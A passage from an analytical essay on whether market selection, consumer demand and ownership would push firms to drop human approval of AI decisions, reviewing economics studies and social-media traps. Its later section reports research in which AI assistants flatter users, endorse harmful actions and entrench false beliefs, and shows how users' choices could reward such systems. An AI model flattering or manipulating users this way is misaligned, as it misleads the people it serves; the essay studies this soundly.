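| The link between traits and replication persists | Only while markets reward the same traits | Perhaps for less time, if technology changes faster |
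| Offspring inherit traits accurately over many generations | No | Yes for software, but not for customers or reputation |
| New members often make up a large part of the population | Rarely | Possibly, if founding a firm is cheap and legal |
| All of this continues through many generations | No | Possibly, if firms found others quickly |

The clearest difference between human-run and AI-run companies is in how they can be copied. A company that imitates a human-run rival sees mainly what the rival does and has to work out the rest. An AI-run company could copy the software that makes its own decisions. If it opened a hundred subsidiaries, all of them would start with the same purchasing policy, and none would lose it because a manager retired.

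However, exact copying removes the variety that selection needs. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions of self-replicating machines. A single error would scramble the instructions completely, so the machines could multiply but could hardly evolve. Similarly, if all firms ran one AI system with the same settings, some would grow faster than others but their policies would stay the same. Selection would require competing AI systems, or copies that had diverged through further training or new instructions.

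New versions could also interrupt inheritance. If developers replace an AI system every few months, its successor may not keep the same policies, even if each version copies itself accurately. A new firm can copy software in minutes, but it still needs customers, capital and perhaps a licence.

So exact copying would remove one obstacle to selection without creating a growth advantage. With a growth advantage of 2% a year, AI purchasing would still take centuries to spread. It would spread faster if AI also sped up growth across the whole economy, because yearly differences in growth could then be larger.

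### Does the market leave only firms that maximise profit?

Economists have long debated whether selection makes firms behave as if they maximised profit. If it does, owners who give up some profit to keep people in charge will eventually lose their businesses.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms cannot aim at maximum profit when the future is uncertain, because any action might turn out well or badly. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever the reasons for their actions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road had them could predict where people would still be travelling, even though no traveller had chosen that road for its petrol stations.

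Alchian applied this reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer says they have not changed the size of their workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have relatively lower costs and are more likely to survive. The average firm will therefore use less labour, even if no employer has reacted to the higher wage.

In Alchian's account, firms need only do better than their actual competitors to survive. So if every firm in an industry requires human approval, the requirement puts none of them at a disadvantage, however much it costs.

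Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms might act out of habit or by chance, but that those whose actions happened to maximise returns would prosper and expand, while the rest would lose resources. He concluded that economists could assume that firms maximise profit. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a 2017 journal issue, calls this the extreme form of the argument and contrasts it with Alchian's claim that selection only favours firms that are better than their competitors.

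Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what conditions Friedman's argument needs. One is that firms keep doing what made them successful, since a firm's growth cannot spread a lucky decision that the firm does not repeat. Winter criticised Alchian for not explaining how firms maintain and copy successful behaviour. He also pointed out that selection has little effect where competition is weak.

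Selection also requires profits to lead to growth. Winter, and later Nelson and Winter, assumed that firms pay for expansion out of their own earnings, so the most profitable firms grow fastest. Nelson and Winter's model also holds prices fixed and gives every firm access to the same technology (Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*), so one way of running a firm is always the best.

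In a real market, prices change as some firms expand, and the growth advantage may change too. Suppose AI purchasing helps firms mainly by letting them respond to bargains first. The advantage might be 4% when few firms use AI purchasing but fall to zero when those firms have half of the market. Their share would then stop growing at half, and firms with human approval would survive indefinitely.

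Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, studied a model in which firms change prices as they grow. Under reasonable conditions, if firms must finance themselves from their own earnings, only those that maximise profit survive in the long run. But the economy may not settle into the efficient state that economists would predict if all firms maximised profit, because changes in prices alter which firms are most profitable, and the process can continue in cycles.

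Survival in this model also depends on how patient the owners are. For example, a firm that earns 10% on its capital and reinvests half of it grows by 5% a year. A firm that earns only 8% but reinvests three quarters grows by 6%, so it eventually becomes larger than its more profitable rival. Owners who accept a lower return to keep people in charge could make up for it by spending less of their profits.

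A firm can also fail because it pays its owners too much. Blume and Easley describe work by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of payments to their owners keep only a limited reserve, which a run of losses can eventually exhaust. The policy that earns the owners the most therefore does not give the firm its best chance of surviving.

Selection may also remove inferior firms slowly or not at all. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which weaker strategies often held out against stronger ones because they were established earlier. This effect could protect well-established human-run firms, but also AI-run firms that serve people badly.

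### Why the oldest firms may not be the best

Alchian warned that long survival may be due to luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would remain after a thousand years. So a company's survival for a hundred years proves little about its management unless one knows how many similar companies started.

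*When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that continued selection can make capable firms less common. It simulates 50 firms whose performance is the sum of skill and luck. Skill is either 1 or 0, with equal probability. A firm gets its luck when it enters the market and keeps it for life, as it might keep a good location. In each period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%.

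If luck follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, the proportion of skilled firms among the survivors keeps rising. With a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme luck is much more common, the proportion rises at first but then falls back to nearly 50%, so firms that have survived for 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than those that have survived for 20.

This happens because the performance a firm needs to survive rises as weaker firms leave. The table shows the probability that a firm performing above a given level is skilled, calculated from the two distributions that Denrell and colleagues use.

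| Performance needed to survive | Skilled, with normal luck | Skilled, with long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 53% |

When luck is long-tailed, a firm that scores more than 10 has almost certainly been extremely lucky, and one extra point from skill makes little difference. Moderate success is therefore better evidence of skill than extreme success.

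The decline disappears if firms draw new luck in each period, because they must pass many tests and skill helps in all of them. It also disappears if firms can survive by reaching a fixed standard instead of beating their rivals. But it remains in a version where no firm closes and the better performers grow by 10% while the others shrink by 10%, and when new firms have a 90% chance of copying a survivor.

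Denrell and colleagues admit that their basic model is a toy that hardly matches any real setting. Average performance in the model also keeps rising even as skill becomes rarer, so customers might not mind. The result matters more to managers who want to know which practices to imitate.

For example, the largest AI-run firms might owe their size to early contracts for cheap computing power. If those contracts lasted for decades and varied enormously in value, the firms' success would be weak evidence about whether removing human approval helps. But Alchian expected managers to copy whatever successful firms have in common, so human approval could disappear through imitation even if removing it had never helped a firm grow.

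## How strong is selection among firms today?

The slow-selection objection depends on how much faster firms grow once they give up a costly practice. Too few AI-run firms exist to compare them directly with firms that keep people in charge. But economists have long measured how much a firm's growth and survival depend on its productivity, and some have tracked employers who paid for a different preference, discrimination against women or black applicants.

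### Productivity gaps between similar firms

The economist Chad Syverson found that American manufacturing plants in the same industry differed greatly in productivity in 1977, even in industries as narrow as ready-mixed concrete. On average, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produced 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same labour, capital and materials, and about four times as much per worker. Syverson adds that researchers almost always find such gaps, and that the gaps persist. If selection were strong, one might expect the least productive firms to have closed, leaving the rest about equally productive.

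Some of the difference in productivity between firms comes from the quality of their workers. Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, studied eight Danish manufacturing and service industries, where the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity was 3.27. After they accounted for workers' pay, schooling and experience, the ratio was still 2.68.

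A persistent gap between strong and weak firms doesn't prove that selection is slow. Even if weak firms close quickly, an industry can always contain some if new ones enter just as fast. Weak firms may also face little competition from the strong firms that statisticians put in the same industry.

Concrete is a good test of this last possibility because it costs so much to transport that builders have to buy it nearby, which makes each area a separate market. In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2001), Syverson reasoned that where demand is dense, plants are close together and builders can easily switch between them. Low-cost plants should then win customers, and the least efficient plants should close. As he predicted, Syverson found that areas with denser demand had higher minimum and average productivity, and smaller productivity differences between plants.

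But competition could also raise productivity without closing any plants, by making managers cut waste. Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, tried to separate the two explanations, again using concrete plants. He measured whether customers moved towards productive plants more in competitive markets, and modelled plants' decisions to close. He also checked how competition affected productivity across the whole range of plants, since closures should raise it mainly at the bottom. He found no evidence that selection was stronger in more competitive markets.

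Backus's result suggests that much of what looks like selection in the concrete industry is firms adapting to competition. If the same held for a practice such as human approval of purchases, tougher competition would lead managers to drop the practice themselves, and few firms would close.

### Efficiency and profit

Studies of selection often measure productivity by revenue, because researchers seldom know what each firm charges. But firms with the same revenue can produce different amounts from the same inputs. Suppose two bakeries each spend $100 on labour, flour and equipment. One makes 120 loaves and sells them for $1 each. The other makes 100 loaves and sells them for $1.20 each, because customers prefer its bread. Both take in $120, so they look equally productive, although the first makes a fifth more bread.

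Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately. Producers that got more output from their inputs tended to charge less, while those that got more revenue from their inputs tended to charge more. Efficiency and demand have separate effects on survival, and their effects on prices move revenue-based productivity in opposite directions. Foster and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had mixed the two effects and understated both.

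So selection may be stronger than revenue-based studies suggest, but it acts on profit, which depends on customers as well as costs. If a bakery keeps human bakers and makes 10% fewer loaves as a result, it earns as much as before if customers will pay about 11% more per loaf, but if they won't pay any more, the lost sales come entirely out of its profit.

### Productivity and growth

In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) looked for selection among 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees, using data from 2000 to 2007. Of these firms, 15,371 were in France, 10,428 in the United Kingdom, 7,296 in Germany and 3,049 in the United States. They measured productivity as value added per employee, where value added is revenue minus all costs except labour.

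They first used a version of the Price equation to separate selection from adaptation in each industry's productivity growth. The selection part, which came from employment moving between firms, was small in all four countries. In the median industry, it made up 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States and 6% in the United Kingdom. In Germany it was −1%, which means employment moved slightly towards less productive firms.

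These figures don't show stronger selection in Britain and the United States, where lighter regulation might lead one to expect it. No industry stood out across the four countries either. Movement between firms accounted for 57% of productivity growth in French textiles, but its contribution was negative in the textile industries of the other three countries.

These percentages compare selection with learning, so a low figure could mean either that selection is slow or that firms learn quickly. To measure selection more directly, Dosi and colleagues estimated how well a firm's productivity predicts its sales growth. In the median industry, productivity explained 19% of the variation in growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the United States and 14% in the United Kingdom. In each country, lasting differences between firms that were unrelated to productivity explained more of the variation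 than productivity did.

Almost all of the explanatory power came from recent changes in productivity. In a typical industry, a firm's sales growth was 0.2 percentage points higher for each 1% of extra productivity this year, but 0.2 points lower for each 1% of extra productivity last year. If a firm becomes 10% more productive and stays that way, its growth rises by about two percentage points in the first year. From the second year on, the two effects cancel out and its growth returns to its original rate.

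If a lasting disadvantage works in the same way, a firm that adopts a practice that lowers its productivity loses a little business once and then grows as fast as its rivals. Under the replicator equation, it would fall further behind every year. On these estimates, a practice that lowered productivity by 10% would reduce a firm's sales by only about 2%, however long the firm kept it.

There are several reasons not to take this result at face value:

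- Dosi and colleagues point out that firms in one industry often do not compete. A small Fiat and a Ferrari are both cars, but few buyers choose between them. Being more productive than one's real rivals could matter a lot even if being more productive than the industry average does not.
- The link between sales and productivity within a year may run the other way. If orders rise while a firm's staff stays the same, both its sales and its value added per employee go up. Dosi and colleagues checked whether past growth affects later productivity, but this does not rule out an effect within the same year.
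- They adjusted revenue for average prices in each industry, and not for each firm's own prices. The criticism that Foster and colleagues make of earlier work therefore applies here too.
- The American firms were all listed on a stock exchange, so they were larger than most. In Britain and the United States, productivity explained more of the growth of firms with fewer than 250 employees than of larger firms.

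The data also do not distinguish firms that closed from firms with missing records, so selection through closure could be stronger than selection through growth. About half of new firms close within five years, according to research that Dosi and colleagues cite. But frequent closures produce strong selection on a practice only if firms with that practice close more often than others.

*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) examined closures among new American firms and found that more productive firms were more likely to survive. However, productivity and profitability together explained only a modest part of the variation in closures, and profitability had no significant effect of its own. The result for profitability is surprising if selection works on profit, as Foster and colleagues' results suggest. Perhaps a new firm's early profits are a poor guide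 to its prospects, since a promising firm may lose money while it expands.

### Discrimination as a costly preference

Most causes of productivity differences are unintended, but an owner who keeps people in charge would be giving up profit on purpose. A closer comparison is with other owners who give up profit for a preference. *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Devah Pager, 2016) traces the economics of such preferences to Gary Becker's 1957 book on discrimination. Becker described employers who pay higher wages to other workers to avoid contact with a group they dislike. This raises their costs, so in a competitive market they should lose out to employers who hire whoever is best value. Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973 that only the least discriminatory firms would survive in the long run.

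If markets quickly eliminate employers who discriminate, they might also eliminate owners who pay to keep human approval of decisions, though the two groups have very different motives.

*Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, 1998) explains the conditions for Becker's prediction. A perfectly competitive market must have enough potential employers who don't share the preference for discriminating. Where competition is weaker but new firms can enter, one such employer may be enough, provided its costs per unit do not rise as it grows. If no new firm can enter, someone who doesn't share the preference can still buy the discriminating firm and run it more profitably.

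Buyouts can replace owners who give up profit because they dislike employing certain people, but not owners who give it up because they enjoy employing people. Suppose a firm could earn a purely profit-minded owner $100,000 a year. Its present owner earns only $90,000 because they avoid hiring women, and they still dislike working with the few they employ. The firm is therefore worth less than $90,000 a year to them, so a buyer can offer a price that suits both. If the owner instead earns $90,000 because they enjoy employing people, and would pay $20,000 a year for that pleasure, the firm is worth $110,000 a year to them, which no profit-minded buyer will match.

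Becker therefore expected that buyouts would not remove employers who favour a group because they like it, although competition for customers might. Owners who want to keep people in charge resemble these employers, because their preference is more like a liking for people than an aversion to machines. As long as they own the firm outright, they can refuse to sell.

#### Plants that employ more women

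Hellerstein and colleagues tested Becker's theory using 1989 data on 3,089 American manufacturing plants. If discrimination by employers holds women's pay below the value of their work, plants that hire more women should earn higher profits. Among the quarter of plants with the largest shares of their industry's output, a workforce with ten percentage points more women was associated with a profit rate 1.6 percentage points higher. Plants with smaller shares showed no clear relationship, perhaps because competition had left them no room to discriminate.

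Hellerstein and colleagues then checked what happened to the top quarter of plants between 1990 and 1995. If selection was at work, plants with more women should have grown faster, and plants with fewer women should have been more likely to change owners. Neither relationship was statistically significant, and Hellerstein and colleagues kept this conclusion when they published the study in 2002.

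The estimates are too imprecise for this result to be strong evidence against selection. When Hellerstein and colleagues compared plants within the narrowest industries, shipments grew 0.4 percentage points less over the five years at plants where women's share of the workforce was ten percentage points higher. The standard error was 2.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −4.6 to +3.9 points. Plants with ten points more women could therefore have grown 0.8 points a year faster without the study detecting it, and an advantage of that size would matter over a century.

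Five years may also be too short for selection to have a visible effect, as Hellerstein and colleagues acknowledge. And they looked for selection in the plants with the most market power, which could best afford a costly preference. Their result therefore fits the view that market power protects such preferences, but it is weak evidence about firms without market power.

#### Employers that favoured white and Latino applicants

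In 2004, Pager and her colleagues measured discrimination directly by sending teams of three young men, one black, one white and one Latino, to apply for jobs at 170 businesses in New York City. The men looked and behaved similarly, and their fictitious CVs listed equal education and experience. White applicants got a callback or a job offer in 31% of cases, Latino applicants in 25% and black applicants in 15%.

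Pager later used a commercial database to check which of these businesses were still operating in 2010. The database had records for 139 of them, and she counted 33 of those as having discriminated against the black applicant. Of those 33, 36% had gone out of business, compared with 17% of the rest. The difference remained when Pager accounted for the businesses' size, sales and industry.

These figures imply annual closure rates of about 7.5% for the discriminating businesses and 3.1% for the others. If the survivors in both groups grew equally fast, the businesses that did not discriminate had a growth advantage of about 4.4 percentage points a year. That is much higher than the productivity studies would suggest. But only about 12 of the 33 discriminating businesses closed, and about six would have closed at the other businesses' rate. With so few closures, the data are compatible with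 any growth advantage from roughly zero to 9 percentage points a year.

Discrimination may not have caused the extra closures. Pager suggests that employers who hire on gut feeling may also make bad decisions about money and investment. Selection would then make discrimination less common, but only because employers who discriminated also tended to manage poorly. An owner who otherwise managed well could keep discriminating at little financial cost.

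The period also included the financial crisis of 2008. Pager chose it partly because a recession might expose inefficiency that would otherwise go unpunished, so a growth advantage measured over those six years probably overstates the advantage in normal times. But one application from each man is a rough test of an employer. Some businesses that Pager counted as discriminating may have passed over the black applicant by chance, and some that she counted as not discriminating may have discriminated against other applicants. Such mistakes would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

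A little more evidence on closures comes from a 2014 study by Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner, described in IndustryWeek's *Companies That Discriminate Fail (Eventually)*. It found that companies with fewer female employees than their industry's average tend to have lower survival rates. Other studies look at industries after deregulation, when stronger competition should help workers who face discrimination. But they rely on relative wages, and Pager notes that wages change for many reasons besides discrimination.

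Pager's results may differ from those of Hellerstein and colleagues because they studied different kinds of firms. Pager's businesses were mostly small, with about 30 employees on average, and went through a severe recession. Hellerstein and colleagues followed manufacturing plants with large market shares through a milder one. Selection against a costly preference could well be strong among Pager's businesses and weak among the manufacturing plants.

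### The growth advantage of dropping a costly practice

None of these studies measures the cost of keeping people in charge, and all their data predate firms' use of generative AI. They can still give a rough range for how much faster a firm would grow if it dropped a mildly costly practice. Suppose human approval of purchases lowers a firm's productivity or sales by 1%.

The low estimate uses Dosi and colleagues' data on French firms, whose growth rates had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. A firm one standard deviation above its industry's average in productivity was about 65% more productive than the average firm. Productivity levels explained almost none of the variation in growth. If they explained as much as 1%, their correlation with growth would be 0.1, and a firm with a 65% lead would grow two percentage points a year faster than average (0.1 × 20). A 1% lead would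 then add 0.04 points a year.

The earlier reinvestment example gives a middle estimate, in which a practice that saves a firm 1% of its sales lets it grow one percentage point a year faster. This assumes that the firm pays for its growth from its own earnings and that customers don't care about the practice.

Pager's result gives a high estimate of 4.4 points. It concerns a different preference, whose cost is unknown, in a period when many businesses closed. The table shows how common human approval would be after fifty years if only selection changed it.

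| Source of the estimate | Growth advantage without human approval | Share after 50 years, starting from 99% | Share after 50 years, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| French manufacturing firms | 0.04 points a year | 99% | 49.5% |
| Reinvested savings | 1 point a year | 98% | 38% |
| Closures in New York | 4.4 points a year | 92% | 10% |

For a practice that costs 1%, selection of between zero and one percentage point a year seems most plausible. If so, the objection that selection is slow is right about selection itself. If nearly every firm keeps human approval, selection would barely reduce that share within a working lifetime, even at one point a year. Once half of firms have dropped human approval for other reasons, such as imitation, the result depends much more on which estimate is right.

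The speed of selection also depends on how much human approval costs. If it cost 10% of sales, then by the reinvestment arithmetic, firms without it would grow ten percentage points a year faster, and firms with it would fall from 99% of the market to half in 46 years. By the French estimate, firms without human approval would grow only about 2.8 points a year faster even if they were twice as productive, and the same fall would take about 165 years. But the French figure is an average over firms that mostly do not compete with one another. Where rivals sell nearly the same product to the same customers, as concrete plants do, a large cost disadvantage would probably matter much sooner.

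## Does human spending and ownership steer what firms do?

A small difference in costs may take decades to move business from one firm to another, but customers can abandon a product in a day. Managers who expect to lose customers can also change the product before any firm closes. Spending can therefore steer firms by giving managers a reason to adapt, even where selection among firms is slow. This makes the human-demand objection stronger than the evidence on productivity suggests.

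Davidson outlines the objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that AI may come to produce most of what people read and watch, but argues that people will decide what sells if they have much more money than AI. Whether they would keep that money is a separate question, and we assume for now that they would.

### The case for human demand

Firms already sell a lot to other firms, and AI could greatly expand this trade. A mine might sell copper to a chip maker, whose chips run an AI system that designs power stations. But each chain of sales ends with a buyer who wants the product for its own sake. If only people have money to spare, that buyer is a person. Davidson argues that firms would then make AI chips only to the extent that the chips helped provide what people want. If people stopped wanting the final product, orders would fall for every firm in the chain, including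 the mine.

People would not need to understand this economy themselves, because they could have AI act for them. Davidson compares AI systems that invest people's savings to venture capitalists, who already invest on other people's behalf. An AI system could also read contracts or warn its user about a harmful product.

Davidson agrees that AI could exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and says TikTok already does. But he thinks people could correct even their own bad choices. He expects the victims to be visibly worse off and to lose status and economic influence, while people who choose things that help them flourish would gain both. Others, including later generations, would then copy the people who flourish.

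Davidson applies similar reasoning to ideas hostile to people. Even if groups that promote human extinction no longer ruined themselves, they would struggle to find customers, because people have strong instincts to stay alive and, he claims, would own huge wealth. He says this argument is not conclusive. The argument depends on what people can observe and on whether they can get something better by changing what they buy.

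### What consumers buy

Buyers can discipline a seller through their spending if they notice what a product does to them, connect the effect to the product and know of a better alternative. A person can do all of this within a minute of buying a bad cup of coffee. If their concentration worsens over months of using an app, however, they might blame work or poor sleep. An AI adviser could help by comparing thousands of users, but some products harm even people who understand them well.

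In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied such products in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money each student would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they might later receive a randomly chosen offer, and that their answers would determine whether they accepted it. They also asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for every participant at their university, including themselves, to give up the app. The table shows the average answers of each app's users.

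| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user quits alone | Needs to receive $55 | Needs to receive $47 |
| The user quits after the other participants have had an offer to quit | Needs to receive $39 | Needs to receive $37 |
| Every participant quits, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A product can sell well and still harm its users. Compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok, a student who gives the average answers is $24 worse off when everyone uses it, including her. If she then quit alone, she would lose another $55, leaving her $79 worse off, so she keeps using it. A researcher who asked only how much money she would need to quit would conclude that TikTok benefits her by $55 every four weeks. A thousand students like her would seem to gain $55,000, but they would actually be $24,000 worse off than if TikTok did not exist on their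 campus.

Better information would not help her, because even an AI adviser that cared only about her interests would tell her to keep the app as long as the others kept it. A competitor could not easily sell her what she wants either, because she wants other people to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap.

They add that sellers in such a market have an incentive to make life worse for people who don't use the product. If TikTok made missing out $10 more unpleasant, the student would need $65 to quit instead of $55, even though the app had not improved. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that Apple's green message bubbles may have a similar effect. iPhones show messages from Android phones in green, which makes it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone.

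By contrast, the students on average still valued Maps, a navigation app, highly when the alternative was for everyone to lose it. A general dislike of technology companies therefore does not explain the results for TikTok and Instagram.

However, only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who refused may value the apps more. Users also disagree with one another, which the estimates don't show. About 60% of TikTok users would pay something to remove it from their campus, but *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46% would pay to remove it and 57% would prefer a world without it. The share of users caught in a trap therefore depends on which question they are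 asked.

#### Paying for self-control

People may also use a product more than they want to because they find it hard to stop. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Some participants could set daily time limits for apps on their phones, and 89% of them did. They used social media for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 16%. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks.

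This partly supports the human-demand objection, because people knew about their self-control problems and a firm could earn money by helping with them. But the team's 2022 paper suggests that people are only partly aware of these problems, so the amount they will pay for a limit probably understates how much it would help them.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems, and that this overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks. But they stress that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it. Estimates of the total benefit to American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for individual platforms. These estimates may be too high because they exclude the harm to people who would rather the platform did not exist.

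#### Do people copy those who flourish?

Copying other people is useful only if you can see who is doing well and why. Allcott and colleagues paid some participants to use less social media, which cut their use by 56 minutes a day for three weeks and raised their reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. That difference is too small to notice in a friend. If well-being is normally distributed, a randomly chosen person who had cut down would have about a 53% chance of being happier than a randomly chosen one who had not.

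Copying works even less well in a product market trap. The student in the TikTok example would see that people who quit alone end up at −$79 while those who stay are at −$24, so she would copy those who stay. She couldn't learn about the better outcome, in which everyone quits, by watching others on campus.

The people others copy may also have helped to create the trap. The Australian university UNSW (2026) describes research on how reluctant people join social networks. Influential people, such as those who are famous online or popular on a campus, can start the process. People who dislike the platform eventually join because they would lose too much socially by staying away. Davidson's argument works better for harms that affect some people but not those around them, such as a gambling app that bankrupts a few of its users.

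### What shareholders and boards demand

Shareholders can vote for directors, sell their shares or accept a takeover bid. To use these powers well, they need to know what the firm is doing and how it affects the things they care about. Profit is relatively easy to check because listed companies publish audited accounts. Shareholders have a much harder time learning whether a company's chatbot makes its users lonely. Ownership is therefore likely to steer firms towards profit more reliably than towards anything else people want.

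Shareholders' control varies greatly between companies today. In 2021, the investment firm Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats on ExxonMobil's board while owning only about 0.02% of the company. It persuaded large funds to vote with it by arguing that ExxonMobil's approach to the energy transition was bad for returns. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the shares, but each of his shares carries ten votes, while most others carry one. This gives him about 60% of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him even if they all agree.

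Many people own shares only through a pension or index fund, whose managers usually vote on their behalf. Someone with $10,000 in a fund that holds 500 companies has an average of $20 in each, too little to justify the time it would take to study any of them. A saver's AI system could read every company's reports and work out how the saver would want to vote. But the fund would still have to let savers direct its votes, and the founders of some companies could still outvote all the other shareholders.

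Even complete control by shareholders would not protect customers who are not shareholders themselves. In the comments on Davidson's notes, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, pointed out that people already produce clickbait to make money. He expects future companies to use AI to compete at this on behalf of human shareholders.

Suppose a company can earn an extra $50 million by selling a product that harms each of a million users by $100. If the users own the company equally, each gains $50 as an owner and loses $100 as a user, so they should vote against the product. If a thousand people own it equally, each gains $50,000 and loses at most $100, so they should vote for it, even though the total harm is twice the profit. Since Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own the capital that matters, the second case is closer to the future he describes.

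### Which AI systems people choose

People's choices among AI systems will favour the ones that serve them only if they can tell good answers from merely pleasant ones. They often can when they ask for a computer program, because they can see whether it works. Advice about a quarrel with a friend is harder to check. A user who follows advice not to apologise never finds out what would have happened if they had apologised.

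Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that the 11 AI systems they tested approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or other harm.

An earlier version of the study, which Cheng and colleagues released in 2025, describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Some talked to a version that tended to endorse what they had done, and the rest to one that did not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version became about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

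So users' choices could reward the system that gives them worse advice. Suppose two AI assistants start with the same number of users, and use invented retention rates of 95% a month for the flattering one and 93% for the other. Ignoring new users, the flattering assistant would have 56% of the remaining users after a year and 78% after five years. Its growth advantage would be about 26% a year, far above the estimates for dropping human approval of purchases. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did. But if people return more often to assistants that flatter them, stronger selection by users would make the problem worse.

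Warnings may not be enough to counter AI flattery. Telling participants that a response came from an AI did not change its effect, according to The Decoder. Cheng told reporters that people sometimes do not notice the flattery (Mountain View Voice, 2026). Users who don't notice it won't look for another assistant to avoid it.

Ordinary use provides similar evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that were not their own or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or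 severe risk received more approval than average.

Whether users noticed a harm depended on its kind. In about 50 cases, people sent a message that the AI had drafted or coached them to write, often to a partner or relative. They could see that the message had backfired, and many immediately regretted sending it. In about 50 other cases, people came to believe elaborate falsehoods, such as conspiracies against them, and most still believed them at the end of the conversation. These people could no longer notice the problem because they judged the AI's advice by the beliefs it had encouraged.

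Approval ratings are not the same as long-term choices. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may actually want to defer to AI. They found the risks concentrated in personal topics, such as relationships and health, which fits the idea that users choose well where they can check the results.

Davidson anticipates much of this when he tries to make the best case against his own view. He imagines companies selling AI that subtly flatters and manipulates people, while developers gradually stop offering truthful AI because it makes them look bad. Customers accept this because the market responds to what they like now, even if it hurts them later. He finds the story more convincing than he expected, but still doubts that it would lead to disaster. AI will have to be truthful where people can check it, and he thinks this may carry over to other subjects. Companies could also use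 truthful systems internally even if they sold flattering ones, though this would protect the companies' own decisions better than it would protect their customers.

### Does culture decide what people want?

This section has so far judged what firms sell by people's wants and treated those wants as fixed. Jan Kulveit, replying to Davidson in the comments, argued that economists usually treat preferences as fixed too, but that they largely come from culture. If AI systems produced most culture, they would influence what people wanted to buy. People could then control all spending but have little influence over what it was meant to achieve.

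Kulveit gave the example of anonymous accounts on X that influence right-wing debate in the United States. He said that people in India and Pakistan run many of them and earn most of their income from their posts. He thinks these people can influence what Elon Musk believes, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer. Kulveit also thinks that Musk holds ideas that are bad for his own well-being. If so, even extreme wealth does not protect people from harmful ideas.

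Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, so they would still control this influence on their preferences. He also suggested that the harmful ideas had generally reduced Musk's power, and that a habit such as constant phone use would not have spread by making him successful. But his first reply has the same weakness as shareholder control, because a company's owners can control its AI perfectly and still use it to change what other people want.

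Another commenter gave the example of Louis XVI's courtiers, who read Voltaire even though he criticised people like them, because few writers were as witty. The commenter thinks AI could end this scarcity of talent. If groups that favour human interests funded only 1% of the AI systems producing content, those systems might still be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and people could choose the content they found more appealing. That would make it harder for hostile ideas to win support through talent alone. But it would also make it easier for people to find entertaining versions of what they already wanted to hear.

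David Krueger, another co-author of Kulveit's paper, was most worried that people would come to believe it is good to give AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible. People start with influence over both the economy and culture, and Davidson asked why their influence over each could not equally well protect the other. However, he accepted that ordinary competition would push culture towards handing decisions to AI even if people kept their money, though he thinks this is dangerous mainly if the AI is misaligned.

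Firms can influence what people want, which complicates the test of whether the economy would produce something different if people wanted something different. Suppose a company sells AI companions, and its advertising persuades people to prefer them to friends. The economy passes the test because production follows demand exactly. One would also have to ask whether people's wants could change when no seller gained from the change.

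### Can owners lose control while keeping their title?

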